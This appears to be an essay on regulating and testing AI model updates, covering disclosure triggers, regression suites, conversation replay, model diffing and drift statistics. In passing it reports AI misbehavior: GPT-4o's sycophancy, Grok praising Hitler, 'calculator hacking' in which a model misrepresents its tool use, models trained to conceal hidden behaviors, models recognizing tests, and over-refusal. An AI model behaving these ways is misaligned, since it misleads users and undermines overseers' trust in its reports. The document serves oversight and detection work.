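When a medical device contains AI that its maker expects to keep improving, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* (Vecchione) explains that the plan sets out the changes the maker intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what their impact will be. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) adds that the maker can then release any update covered by the plan without another application. Updates outside the plan go through the usual process.

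Suppose a company sells software that looks for signs of stroke in brain scans. Its plan might allow retraining on scans from new hospitals, provided the new version misses no more strokes than the old one on a fixed set of images. The company would have to choose its test and passing score before it knew how the new version performed, which would make a bad result harder to explain away.

AI developers could publish similar plans for routine updates, but the method works best for a product with a single purpose. A plan for GPT-4o could have listed better use of feedback and memory among its expected changes. The April 2025 update, which made the model more sycophantic, might have passed every test in that plan unless one of them measured sycophancy.

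### Banks

With their supervisors' permission, large banks in the European Union can use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are. The riskier the loans, the more capital a bank must hold to absorb losses, so a bank has a reason to prefer a model that makes its loans look safer.

In 2014 the European Commission set numerical triggers for changes to these models, in Delegated Regulation 529/2014. A bank applies them to its risk-weighted exposures, which are roughly the amounts it has lent, adjusted for risk. For credit risk, the original regulation had three tiers:

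| Effect of the change | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Lowers the bank's total risk-weighted exposures by at least 1.5%, or those the model covers by at least 15% | Get permission first |
| Lowers the exposures the model covers by at least 5% | Notify the supervisor first |
| Smaller effect | Notify the supervisor afterward |

The regulation also lists types of change that belong in a higher tier whatever their numerical effect. For example, a bank needs permission to change its definition of when a borrower has defaulted. Banks may not split one material change into several smaller ones, and if in doubt they must choose the higher tier.

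Separate thresholds for the whole bank and for the loans that a single model covers are useful because a change could barely affect the bank's total while greatly reducing the capital it holds against mortgages. Averages can also hide large changes in AI models, as the unlearning experiment on three open models showed. A developer could apply a strict threshold to the average across subjects and a looser one to each subject, and report an update that crosses either.

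The bank thresholds count only decreases, because supervisors mainly worry about banks holding too little capital. A duty to report off-target changes would have to count increases as well, since a rise in refusals can matter as much as a fall.

Banks can apply a numerical trigger fairly easily because they know what to measure. They run the old and new models on the same loans and compare the totals. An AI developer can run two versions of a chatbot on the same questions, but instead of one total it gets a separate result for each behavior it thought to test.

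### Sorting AI updates by type

A trigger based on the type of change avoids this problem, because a developer knows what it changed before running any tests. The Future Society proposed one after studying 143 changelogs that Anthropic, DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI published between October 2023 and January 2025. It sorted the updates into eight types and matched each to the sources of systemic risk named in the EU's AI Act and code of practice.

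*Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption* reports that 61.1% of the updates could increase systemic risk, for example by adding features, improving capabilities or bringing a model to more users. Only 4.8% focused on safety and security. It also reports that updated models scored an average of 10.2% higher on graduate-level questions and 32.3% higher on mathematical reasoning than they had at first release.

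The 61.1% figure covers updates of a kind that could raise risk, but the researchers did not test whether each one did. Adding web search to a chatbot is included, for instance, even if nothing goes wrong. The count also relies on what developers wrote in their changelogs, so an update described as a small improvement in tone would look harmless even if it had made the model flatter its users.

The Future Society would give updates three kinds of treatment:

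- A full risk assessment for updates that expand capabilities, add features or bring a model to new platforms. Its examples include web search in Mistral's chatbot and the launch of Google's Gemini app on iPhones.
- A simplified assessment, or none, for minor performance improvements and updates to developer tools.
- Encouragement for updates that improve safety.

This would direct effort toward new capabilities but handle off-target changes badly. The Future Society uses GPT-4o's sycophancy to show why updates need oversight, yet OpenAI could plausibly have called that update a minor improvement and given it a simplified assessment. Safety updates need encouragement, but they also need testing for over-refusal. The Future Society does recommend monitoring how updates affect behavior over time, which could catch some of what its categories miss.

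Lawmakers might try to define the categories more precisely by the amount of computing power used. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025), in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, consider this for companies that modify someone else's model. With a specific criterion, such as the amount of computing used, a company can easily tell whether the law applies. A general criterion, such as whether the company has reason to believe it has raised risk to an unacceptable level, fits the law's purpose better and needs fewer revisions, but leaves companies less certain. Williams and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of criteria.

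The computing power used in an update is a poor guide to its side effects. Williams and colleagues cite research on cheap ways to improve a finished model, most of which raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. They also cite a study in which fine-tuning on harmless, widely used data weakened a model's safety training. The faulty instructions that led Grok to praise Hitler in July 2025 required no training.

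*Position* (2026) argues that governance must address capability gains that come from outside the model, and recommends exploring ways to monitor AI after deployment. A list of covered updates should therefore include changes to system prompts, filters, tools and the default amount of reasoning, as well as to the weights.

### Release dates or fixed dates

Many AI companies already test a model and publish a system card when they release it, so lawmakers might tie new reporting duties to releases. A report at release can also warn users before they rely on the new version.

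However, companies often rush to release models. If a report can hold up the launch, staff will be under pressure to finish it quickly, and safety researchers may have to drop more useful work to do so. A duty to report only at release also wouldn't cover models that a company uses only internally, where some of the most serious risks could arise. It might give the company a reason to keep a model private for longer.

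A fixed schedule would avoid much of this. If developers reported every quarter, their staff would have time to investigate, and the reports could cover internal models too. Developers could also leave out sensitive details about an upcoming product until the next report. But a report may arrive after the risk it describes. That matters less if each model is only slightly different from the last, because evidence about the older model is then also some evidence about the newer one. If models start to improve much faster, developers will have to report more often.

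These arguments are strongest for dangers that grow gradually with capability, but an off-target change can arrive in a single update and affect customers the same day. OpenAI moved its "chat-latest" name to a new model on August 6, 2026, and again on October 7. A quarterly report on the August model, published at the end of September, would have reached customers about eight weeks after they started using it and one week before OpenAI replaced it. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o was in full use for only a few days, so a quarterly report could have explained the mistake but not prevented any harm.

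Regulators also have to read what they receive. The NRC Office of the Inspector General examined how NRC staff handled periodic updates to nuclear plants' safety reports. Staff were supposed to review each update within 90 days and consider the operator's summaries of changes made without approval. In the two branches it checked, staff had reviewed only 5 of the 21 latest updates on time, and 9 reviews took more than a year. Only two reviews referred to the summaries. One project manager thought another group was responsible for reading them.

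Despite these problems, scheduled checks can reveal changes that nobody recognized as updates. For example, few developers would think to report a routine load-balancing change like Anthropic's in August 2025. Scheduled checks can also catch gradual drift by comparing the current model with one from a year earlier.

It therefore makes sense to use both dates. A developer could publish a short notice when it releases an update, containing whatever its tests have found, and follow it with a fuller quarterly report.

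### A two-stage trigger

A reporting trigger based on an update's intended effects will miss off-target changes, and one based on its actual effects will miss any that the developer hasn't tested for. Using separate triggers for testing and reporting solves this problem.

A developer would have to run a regression suite, a fixed set of tests, on the old and new versions whenever it changed the weights, system prompt, filters, tools or default reasoning. Because the type of change would trigger testing, the developer would not have to predict side effects or decide whether the update was important. Retraining would require a broader suite than a small edit to the prompt. In an emergency, the developer could release the change first and test it later. Having to finish testing first would have delayed OpenAI's stopgap prompt for GPT-4o.

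The results would then determine whether the developer has to report. It would have to do so if any of these were true:

- A score had moved by more than a set amount in either direction, on average or in a single subject, compared with either the previous version or the last version that had a full report.
- Testers or users had credibly described a specific change, even if the scores had not moved.
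- The developer had changed its tests, so that it could not make a fair comparison.

The size of a change could determine when it must be reported, as it does for banks. A large change would require notice before release, and a moderate one on the day of release. Smaller changes would go into the quarterly report, along with a list of every update and the results of a scheduled check on the live product. None of this would require a regulator's approval.

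The table applies this trigger to four earlier cases.

| Update | Would the developer have to test? | Would it have to report? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | Yes, because of retraining | If the suite covered sycophancy, or if testers' unease counted as a warning |
| Grok, July 2025 | Yes, because of new instructions | If the suite included extremist posts |
| Claude's load balancing, August 2025 | Probably not | If the scheduled check was sensitive enough |
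| Claude Code's 100-word limit, April 2026 | Yes, because of a new system prompt | If the suite was broad enough and the threshold was below 3% |

In each case, the report depends on what the tests cover. The testers' unease about GPT-4o may have been too vague to count as describing a specific change.

Developers will therefore miss some changes and learn about them from users. They should have to report each such change when they discover it and add a test for it to the regression suite, as OpenAI did for sycophancy after withdrawing its update. The San Onofre case is also a reason to give an outsider the means to run different tests, since the NRC's inspectors found the fast flow with their own computer model.

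## Searching for changes nobody expected

Developers can report only the changes they find, so a disclosure rule must also require them to search for changes. The hard part is deciding how much searching to require, because no list of behaviors to check can be complete. Ciaperoni and colleagues point out that people can send a language model a practically unlimited range of requests, and that any finite set of tests covers only some of them.

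OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a change that no reasonable list of behaviors to test would have included. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's answers, and "gremlin" 52% more often. OpenAI noticed only because users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and a safety researcher who had seen "goblin" in a few answers asked colleagues to count uses of the word too. When the habit grew stronger in GPT-5.4, OpenAI traced it to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two-thirds of its uses of "goblin". A reward signal meant to make that personality playful had favored answers that mentioned such creatures, and the habit had spread to answers given without the personality. This habit was mostly harmless, but a worse one could spread in the same way.

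### Fixed regression suites

Each test in a regression suite pairs a prompt with a rule for grading the answer, so running the suite on both versions of a model scores each version on each behavior. Suites work well for side effects that developers already expect, such as over-refusal.

A test suite can miss a change even in an area it covers if it records too little of each answer. In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) edited ten facts in a small Llama model. A standard test of personality and values, which measures only whether a model leans toward "Yes" or "No", showed almost no change, but the model's full answers had changed a great deal. It often described entertainers as political figures linked to Albania or the Soviet Union, probably because one of the edits concerned Albania's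 capital, Tirana. It was also more willing to justify harm or deception.

Suites also tend to contain unusually hard prompts, so their results may not reflect ordinary use. One of OpenAI's suites consists of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. OpenAI's researchers looked at 13 cases in which a type of forbidden content later became at least 1.5 times more or less common among users. The suite had correctly predicted the direction of change in seven of them, about as many as would be expected by chance.

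### Replaying real conversations

The same researchers, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested an alternative that uses fresh prompts from real users:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
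3. Use another model to search these replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Count each known kind, which gives a forecast of how common it will be after release.
5. After release, count again in real conversations and check the forecast.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) applied this method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. The method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of the 13 cases. Its median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

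For GPT-5.4, however, assuming that nothing would change worked about as well overall as replaying conversations, which gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories. Replaying did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, giving the better forecast in 8 of those 11 categories. These larger changes are the most important ones to catch under a disclosure duty.

The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error seems to have come from differences between the test setup and the live product. The researchers also went back to GPT-5.1, where calculator hacking first appeared, and concluded that the method would have revealed the behavior before release.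 Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they identified in those releases.

This method can't be expected to measure behavior that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It also tests only one reply per conversation, so it would miss a change that builds up over many turns. The sample left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and everything sent through the programming interface that downstream developers use to access OpenAI's models. A start-up's mental-health assistant would therefore not have been represented.

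Replaying an agent's work is harder, because the agent may need files or websites that have since changed. For coding agents, OpenAI had another model imitate the tools, using a copy of the original code and records of earlier tool calls. A model could distinguish these simulated sessions from real ones no better than chance. Developers need a method like this because a model can look well aligned in chat and still misbehave as an agent, as MacDiarmid and colleagues found. Models also rarely suspect that replayed conversations are tests, so they are less likely to behave differently because they are being tested.

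### Comparing the two versions' answers

The methods so far work best when someone has already named the behavior to look for. An open-ended comparison starts from the models' answers instead. Pope and colleagues group prompts by topic and have both versions of a model answer them. For each topic, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes a hypothesis about how the versions differ. A second language model, which isn't told which version wrote which answer, then rates how well each of a new set of answers fits the hypothesis's description of one version or the other. The researchers keep the hypothesis only if these ratings reliably separate the two versions.

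To test this method, Pope and colleagues secretly instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personas. The method identified the persona in every run, and on average in 65% of the topics unrelated to that persona.

They then examined a model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Across 135 topics about personality and values, no hypothesis survived. When the prompts instead asked the models to complete sentences, many about particular people, roughly 10 of 50 hypotheses survived. The retrained model more often left blanks, got facts wrong or gave vague answers, though the effect was mild. Anyone who used only the first set of prompts would have concluded that the training had no side effects.

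The comparison is cheap, at about nine cents to generate and check a hypothesis, or about $18 for 200. But it shows typical behavior, so it may miss rare failures, and it can find only differences that appear in the answers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared a Gemma model with a copy trained to assume that the user is a woman. Neither of the paper's two comparison methods detected that assumption using 1,000 prompts from real users, few of which called for an answer that would reveal it. Both methods did detect side effects of the training, which had made the model's answers shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken.

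### Comparing the models' internals

A hidden assumption might still be visible inside the model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares internal model diffing to the tools that show programmers which lines of code have changed, so they don't have to reread the whole program. Anthropic used the technique in Claude Sonnet 4.5's system card to track how the model came to recognize tests during training.

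Kassem and colleagues developed a version called MNEME to predict side effects. They run the same ordinary text, about 200 million tokens (words or parts of words), through the old and new models and record the activity at one layer of each. A program called a crosscoder breaks this activity down into roughly 100,000 features, such as one that responds to religious text, and measures how strongly each model uses each feature. A language model then describes the features that grew or shrank and sorts them into categories. The method doesn't need the data used in the update.

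Researchers tested MNEME in three scenarios. In the first, they removed hazardous knowledge from three models. In the second, they trained a model on insecure code, which caused emergent misalignment. In the third, they gave a model seemingly harmless training that made it more willing to follow harmful instructions. The table shows how accurately MNEME predicted the side effects, compared with GPT-4o's guesses and random choice.

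| Training | Side effect to predict | MNEME | GPT-4o's guess | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing hazardous knowledge | Weaker exam subjects | 92% to 98% | Much lower | 47% |
| Insecure code | Weaker exam subjects | 92% | 46% | 50% |
| Insecure code | Harmful behavior | 68% | 28% | 50% |
| Ten examples of total obedience | Harmful behavior | 82% | 37% | 49% |
| Ordinary instruction-following data | Harmful behavior | 93% | 94% | 50% |

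These results are less impressive than they look. After the insecure-code training, MNEME identified only 63% of the exam subjects that had declined. In the three tests of harmful behavior, the reported scores imply that every item was a real side effect. A method that always predicted harm would have scored 100%, so those tests can't show how often MNEME raises false alarms. In the last test, GPT-4o did slightly better than MNEME just by guessing. Kassem and colleagues also caution that MNEME finds correlations and can't prove that an update caused a change.

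Access to a model's internals may not make a search more successful. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to have a hidden behavior, such as flattery or loyalty to a particular country, and to avoid admitting it. They had an AI investigator question each model and make ten guesses at the behavior. With chat alone, one of the guesses was right 35.5% of the time. The best additional tool, which had the model continue many pieces of text, raised this to 58.0%, and tools that examined the model's internals were less effective than this one. Ordinary side effects of an update are probably easier to find, because these models had learned to conceal their behavior and the investigator had no earlier version for comparison.

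### Asking the updated model

Finding unexpected changes would be much simpler if an updated model could describe them itself. Results published in August 2026 suggest that models don't yet do this well. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 models that people had fine-tuned for various purposes and shared online. They measured how each model's willingness to comply with harmful requests had changed in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks, and then asked the models whether they had become safer, riskier or neither.

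Without special training, the models did worse than random guessing. Yoshida and colleagues therefore trained an add-on that helps a model answer such questions, partly by giving it information about how fine-tuning changed its internal activity. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models not used to train the add-on, next to the score from always giving the most common answer.

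| Original model | Categories | With the add-on | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Familiar | 72.6% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | New | 56.3% | 48.4% |
| Gemma3-12B | Familiar | 60.6% | 53.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | New | 51.9% | 51.0% |

The Gemma models' answers were almost useless for new categories, which matter most in a search for unexpected changes. Self-reports also cover only the categories someone thinks to ask about. A developer could use them to decide what to test first, but a model's statement that it has become safer shouldn't count as evidence that it has.

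### Testing from outside

Outsiders can usually study a commercial model only by sending it prompts and reading its answers, but they can learn a lot this way. Kempf and colleagues sent their 1,000 prompts to two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found differences that Google had not documented. The share of answers containing a table had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%, and the share containing mathematical notation from 5.2% to 11.1%. The increase in tables could break a downstream developer's app if the app can't display them.

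Outsiders can also replay public conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) used about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. On average, their estimates of how often recent OpenAI models misbehaved were within about a factor of three of the true rate. Estimates made without access to the models' reasoning were only somewhat worse. The method also detected calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate.

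Estimates based on WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for misbehavior connected with agents, such as lying about tools, than for other categories. The dataset consists mostly of short chats from before agents were common. Only OpenAI could discover this weakness, because only it knew the true rates. Other testers will need developers to check public datasets against private ones and publish how well they match.

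Outside testers also need the old version to compare with the new one. When OpenAI points the name "chat-latest" to a new model, testers who didn't save the previous model's answers may have no baseline. A disclosureduty could require developers to keep the previous version available for a few months after each update.

### How far the search should extend

Carmakers already have to look for side effects of software updates. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), which took effect in January 2021, requires them to assess whether an update affects functions and systems beyond the one it changes, and to inform users. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, lists what a manufacturer must record for each update:

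- its purpose
- the systems or functions it may affect
- whether it affects the requirements under which regulators approved the vehicle
- how and under what conditions the vehicle can install it
- confirmation that the manufacturer has properly tested it

Two of these records would be useful for AI. A statement of an update's purpose would help distinguish target effects from off-target changes. A list of functions the update may affect would make developers think about side effects before release, and would later show whether they had overlooked an obvious one. A carmaker can work out much of its list from how the parts connect. If new battery software sends signals to the brakes, engineers know to test the brakes. But nobody has a comparable diagram of a language model, so a developer's list will always be incomplete, and the developer also needs a search that doesn't depend on the list.

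The search also needs a limit. This problem arose in environmental law in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). Several Utah counties had proposed an 88-mile railway into the oil-producing Uinta Basin. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. A federal appeals court threw out the railway's approval, partly because the agency had not sufficiently analyzed the extra oil drilling and refining that the railway might encourage.

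The Supreme Court reversed that decision 8–0 in May 2025. It held that the agency didn't have to consider the effects of other projects "separate in time or place" from the railway. Three of the eight justices agreed with the result but not with the majority's reasoning. Sive, Paget & Riesel's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Scope of Federal Agency Review Under NEPA* notes that many agencies have since revised their rules on indirect effects, citing the case.

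A similar limit would suit AI updates. A developer should have to examine how its own model behaves, including in long conversations and when it works as an agent. The developer shouldn't have to predict what users will do after a refusal, or test every product that other companies build on the model. Those companies can test their own products if they know the model has changed.

The other half of the ruling doesn't apply well to AI developers. In a passage quoted by ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, the Court told judges to defer to an agency's choices about what to study as long as they fall within a "broad zone of reasonableness". But the agency in this case was a public body studying a railway that others wanted to build. An AI developer would be studying its own product, so it should have less freedom to decide what to study.

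### A bounded search

A reasonable duty could require four kinds of search. The April 2025 GPT-4o update, which made the model sycophantic, shows what each might have caught.

Every developer would run regression tests on the same basic behaviors, including sycophancy, honesty, refusals of harmless requests, compliance with harmful ones, and accuracy in each major subject. A decent test of sycophancy would probably have caught the problem.

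**Areas linked to the update.** The developer would list what each change might plausibly affect and test those areas more thoroughly. The April update rewarded the model for users' thumbs-up ratings, so flattery belonged on the list. The update also changed how the model used memory, which OpenAI later found sometimes makes sycophancy worse, so tests with memory switched on might have revealed more. This targeted testing would have worked only if someone at OpenAI had recognized these links beforehand.

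The developer would rerun a random sample of recent conversations on the new model. OpenAI admitted afterward that it had not fully recognized how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A random sample would have included such conversations even if nobody had thought to test for them. But somebody would have had to judge the replies by something other than whether users liked them, which is mostly what OpenAI's A/B test had measured.

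In an open-ended comparison, a language model would compare the two versions' answers to that sample and describe any consistent differences. Nobody would have needed to think of sycophancy in advance. Users noticed the change within days, so it was probably large enough for the comparison to detect. A finding that "the new version praises the user's plans more often" would have given OpenAI's uneasy testers something specific to check.

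These searches would still miss some changes. If only one answer in 10,000 mentioned a goblin, a comparison of 1,000 answers would probably include no such answer. Larger samples would find rarer changes but never all of them, so the rules should set the size of each search in advance. A developer that carried out all four parts properly would have met its duty to look, even if users later found something it had missed.

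## How much evidence a reported change needs

A search for off-target changes will find some apparent changes that are due to chance. Language models answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, so two runs of the same version rarely get identical scores. Before reporting an apparent change, a developer needs separate evidence on whether behavior changed, by how much, whether the update caused the change, and whether it matters.

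Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot to stop it from helping people make poisons. The developer then tests the old and new versions on ordinary medical questions, such as how much ibuprofen an adult can take. The old version refuses 4.0% of them and the new one refuses 5.5%.

### Did refusals rise?

The usual tool is a difference test, which assumes that nothing changed and asks how surprising the results would then be. It divides the observed difference by its standard error, roughly the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce:

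z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new refusal rates, p is their average, and n is the number of independent prompts given to each version. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which would happen about 5% of the time if nothing had changed.

With 1,000 prompts per version, z is about 1.6, so the developer would have to report no significant difference. Readers could mistake this for evidence that refusals had not risen, even though a test of this size would detect a true rise of 1.5 points only about a third of the time. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.4 points to a rise of 3.4.

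With 5,000 prompts per version and the same two rates, z is about 3.5. The developer would now report a rise, probably of between 0.7 and 2.3 points, even though the models behaved the same way in both tests and only the amount of testing differed.

### Testing 200 behaviors at once

If a regression suite tests 200 behaviors that have not changed, about 10 will look significantly different by chance at the 5% level. The Bonferroni correction reduces these false positives by dividing the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For 200 tests, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.025%, so a change needs a z-score of about 3.7 to count as significant.

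The rise in medical refusals, at 3.5, falls just short of the threshold. Under this standard, the developer would say it had shown no difference, but if it had tested only medical refusals, it would have had to report the same result. This is perverse for a disclosure duty, because a developer that tests more behaviors has less to report.

A better approach is to choose candidates with the uncorrected test and then retest them on fresh prompts. If 12 of the 200 behaviors passed the first round, the second round would only need to correct for 12 tests, and the required z would fall to about 2.9. A real rise in refusals of this size would probably pass.

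### Showing that nothing changed

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that there is none. For that, a developer needs an equivalence test, which reverses the starting assumption. It assumes that the two versions differ by at least a stated margin, and the developer must collect enough evidence to reject that. In practice, the developer calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and checks that all of it lies within the margin. (The interval is 90% because the test checks each end separately, with a 5% chance of error at each.)

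Suppose the equivalence margin is 2 percentage points in either direction. With 5,000 prompts per version, the interval for the increase in refusals runs from about 0.8 to 2.2 points. The developer can't claim equivalence, because refusals may have risen by more than 2 points. With 20,000 prompts per version and the same rates, the interval would shrink to between 1.2 and 1.8 points. The developer would then have shown that refusals rose, but by less than the margin, so the two versions would count as both "different" and "equivalent".

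Equivalence tests also give developers a reason to test properly. A small, careless experiment produces a wide interval, which makes the claim of no change fail in an equivalence test. In a difference test, the same wide interval helps a developer who would rather find nothing. *The use of statistical tools in field testing*, which concerns the effects of genetically modified crops on wildlife, argues for equivalence testing because it leaves whoever claims safety responsible for running good experiments with enough statistical power.

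### Giving both versions the same prompts

So far, each version has had its own random set of prompts. If the developer gives both versions the same 5,000, it can look at exactly which outcomes changed. The old version refuses 200 of them and the new one 275. Suppose the new version refuses 100 that the old one answered, and answers 25 that the old one refused. The calculation then uses only those 125 prompts:

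z = (100 − 25) / √(100 + 25) ≈ 6.7

The 90% interval narrows to between 1.1 and 1.9 points. The table shows what the developer would have to say in each case.

| Standard | 1,000 separate prompts per version | 5,000 separate prompts per version | The same 5,000 prompts for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference test | No difference shown | Refusals rose | Refusals rose |
| Difference test, corrected for 200 behaviors | No difference shown | No difference shown | Refusals rose |
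| Equivalence within 2 points | Not shown | Not shown | Shown |

The advantage depends on how consistent the models are. If each version refused prompts at random, about 450 outcomes would change instead of 125, and z would fall back to about 3.5.

Paraphrasing prompts to get more of them adds less evidence than the larger count suggests. Kaplan used six paraphrases of each question and found that the answers were similar enough to make the variance of a comparison up to three times as large as it would be with independent prompts. If the variance also tripled for the 5,000 separate medical prompts, they would be worth only about 1,700 independent ones, and z would drop from 3.5 to 2.0.

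For prompts given to both versions, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, also propose tracking the share whose outcome changes, such as from an answer to a refusal or a referral to a human. In this example the share is 125 out of 5,000, or 2.5%. The measure can reveal changes that cancel out in the refusal rate. If the new version had refused 100 questions that the old one answered and answered 100 that the old one refused, the refusal rate would be the same, but 4% of outcomes would have changed.

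Abbas and colleagues point out that some of these changes may be improvements, and that the measure misses changes in the content of answers. A chatbot that began recommending dangerous doses would still count as "answering". The measure also needs a baseline for randomness. Kaplan cites a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version gave a different answer when asked again 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. A share of 2.5% could therefore be ordinary noise, and the developer should run the old version twice to check. The imbalance between 100 new refusals and 25 new answers is better evidence, since random changes should go in both directions about equally often.

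### Rare behavior

Some of the most serious behaviors are so rare that a test may find no cases. If a behavior has a true rate of p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n. After 1,000 trials without a case, the true rate could still be 0.3%, and after 5,000 it could be 0.06%. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 trials with no cases.

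OpenAI found calculator hacking in about 35 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. At that rate, a test of 1,000 replies would miss the behavior about 70% of the time. Even if two versions each show zero cases in 1,000 trials, the rate might have risen twentyfold, from 0.01% to 0.2%. The developer should therefore report an upper bound on the rate for each version rather than say the behavior is absent.

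Low rates are also hard to compare. Kaplan calculates that a study needs about 4,000 independent replies from each version to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9%. Thousands of replies to the same few questions don't meet this requirement because they aren't independent. Kaplan argues that the well-known eight-question test for emergent misalignment effectively provides only eight independent observations, however many answers researchers collect.

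For a severe behavior, though, one verified case may be enough to act on. Suppose a user finds a prompt that makes the new version encourage suicide. The developer can run that prompt 300 times on each version. If the old version never encourages suicide, its rate on that prompt is probably below 1%. If the new version does it 30 times, the behavior on that prompt has clearly changed, even though nobody knows how often users write such prompts.

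### Mistakes by AI graders

An AI grader has two error rates that matter. Its sensitivity is the share of real refusals it recognizes, and its specificity is the share of proper answers it correctly leaves alone. If people have checked enough replies to estimate both, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for correcting the result:

true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

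If the grader recognizes 90% of refusals and mistakes 1% of proper answers for refusals, the measured rates of 4.0% and 5.5% correspond to true rates of about 3.4% and 5.1%. The true rise is therefore slightly larger than the measured one.

Kaplan argues that a grader's biases cancel out when it compares two versions of a model, as long as they are the same for both. But an update can change those biases. Suppose the new version adds more warnings to its answers, and the grader mistakes 2.5% of those answers for refusals instead of 1%. The true refusal rate is then still about 3.4%, and the grader's errors account for all of the apparent rise.

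*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real models. Fiedler had AI judges mark exam answers by two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, and scored each judge by adding its sensitivity and specificity and subtracting 1. A perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores 0. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. When Fiedler assumed that a judge had the same error rates for both models, one corrected comparison ranked the wrong model as more accurate, with high confidence. Even in mathematics, where the judges did better, Mistral Large's raw marks put one model 4.6 points ahead when the other was actually ahead by 0.3 points.

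Two versions of the same chatbot are probably more alike than Gemma and Qwen, so a grader's errors should usually differ less between them. But style often changes between versions, and this could affect the grader's errors. People should therefore check a sample of replies from each version. In the medical example, they could read all 475 replies that the grader marked as refusals. If the extra warnings caused the reported change, they would find about 150 real refusals from each version.

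### Checking again and again

Developers also monitor a model after release. If a developer runs an ordinary difference test at the 5% significance level every day and stops at the first significant result, the overall chance of a false alarm is far above 5%.

*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) solves this with a sequential test, which a developer can check as often as it likes. In the test, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets, one batch of replies at a time, that the two versions differ by more than a set tolerance. The odds are set so that the gambler can't expect to make money if the difference is within the tolerance. The developer declares a change if the gambler's money ever reaches $20, and the chance of that happening when the difference is within the tolerance is at most 1 in 20.

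Richter and colleagues tried this test on models whose safety training they had deliberately weakened. It detected even the least altered versions almost 80% of the time, using at most 2,000 replies, and its false alarm rate stayed below 5%. The test needs only the models' replies, so a regulator could run it from outside.

Whether a test flags a change depends heavily on the tolerance. The researchers trained five versions of a Llama model on tasks unrelated to toxic language, and all five became more toxic. One became more toxic than a Llama model trained to refuse less. When the researchers set the tolerance to the difference that changing the sampling settings makes in an unchanged model, the test flagged all five versions. It flagged fewer at larger tolerances.

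The method can miss narrow changes, such as new behavior triggered only by a hidden phrase that ordinary prompts never contain. It also can't prove that a model stayed the same. If the gambler never reaches $20, the developer knows only that it has not found enough evidence of a change.

### Measuring how precise a test is

Kaplan's October 2026 instrument for detecting drift in a model's dispositions shows how developers could report the precision of their tests. When 40 unchanged model setups each answered the questions about self-interested behavior twice, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% interval wrongly indicated a difference in 2 of the 40 cases, matching the expected 5%.

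Kaplan also calculated the smallest drift that each test would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 times the standard error. With 30 questions, each worded six ways, the smallest detectable drift was about 3 points for a model that nearly always gave the desired answer, and 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more. A set of 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 to 23 points, so a developer relying on it could easily miss a 10-point rise in compliance with such requests.

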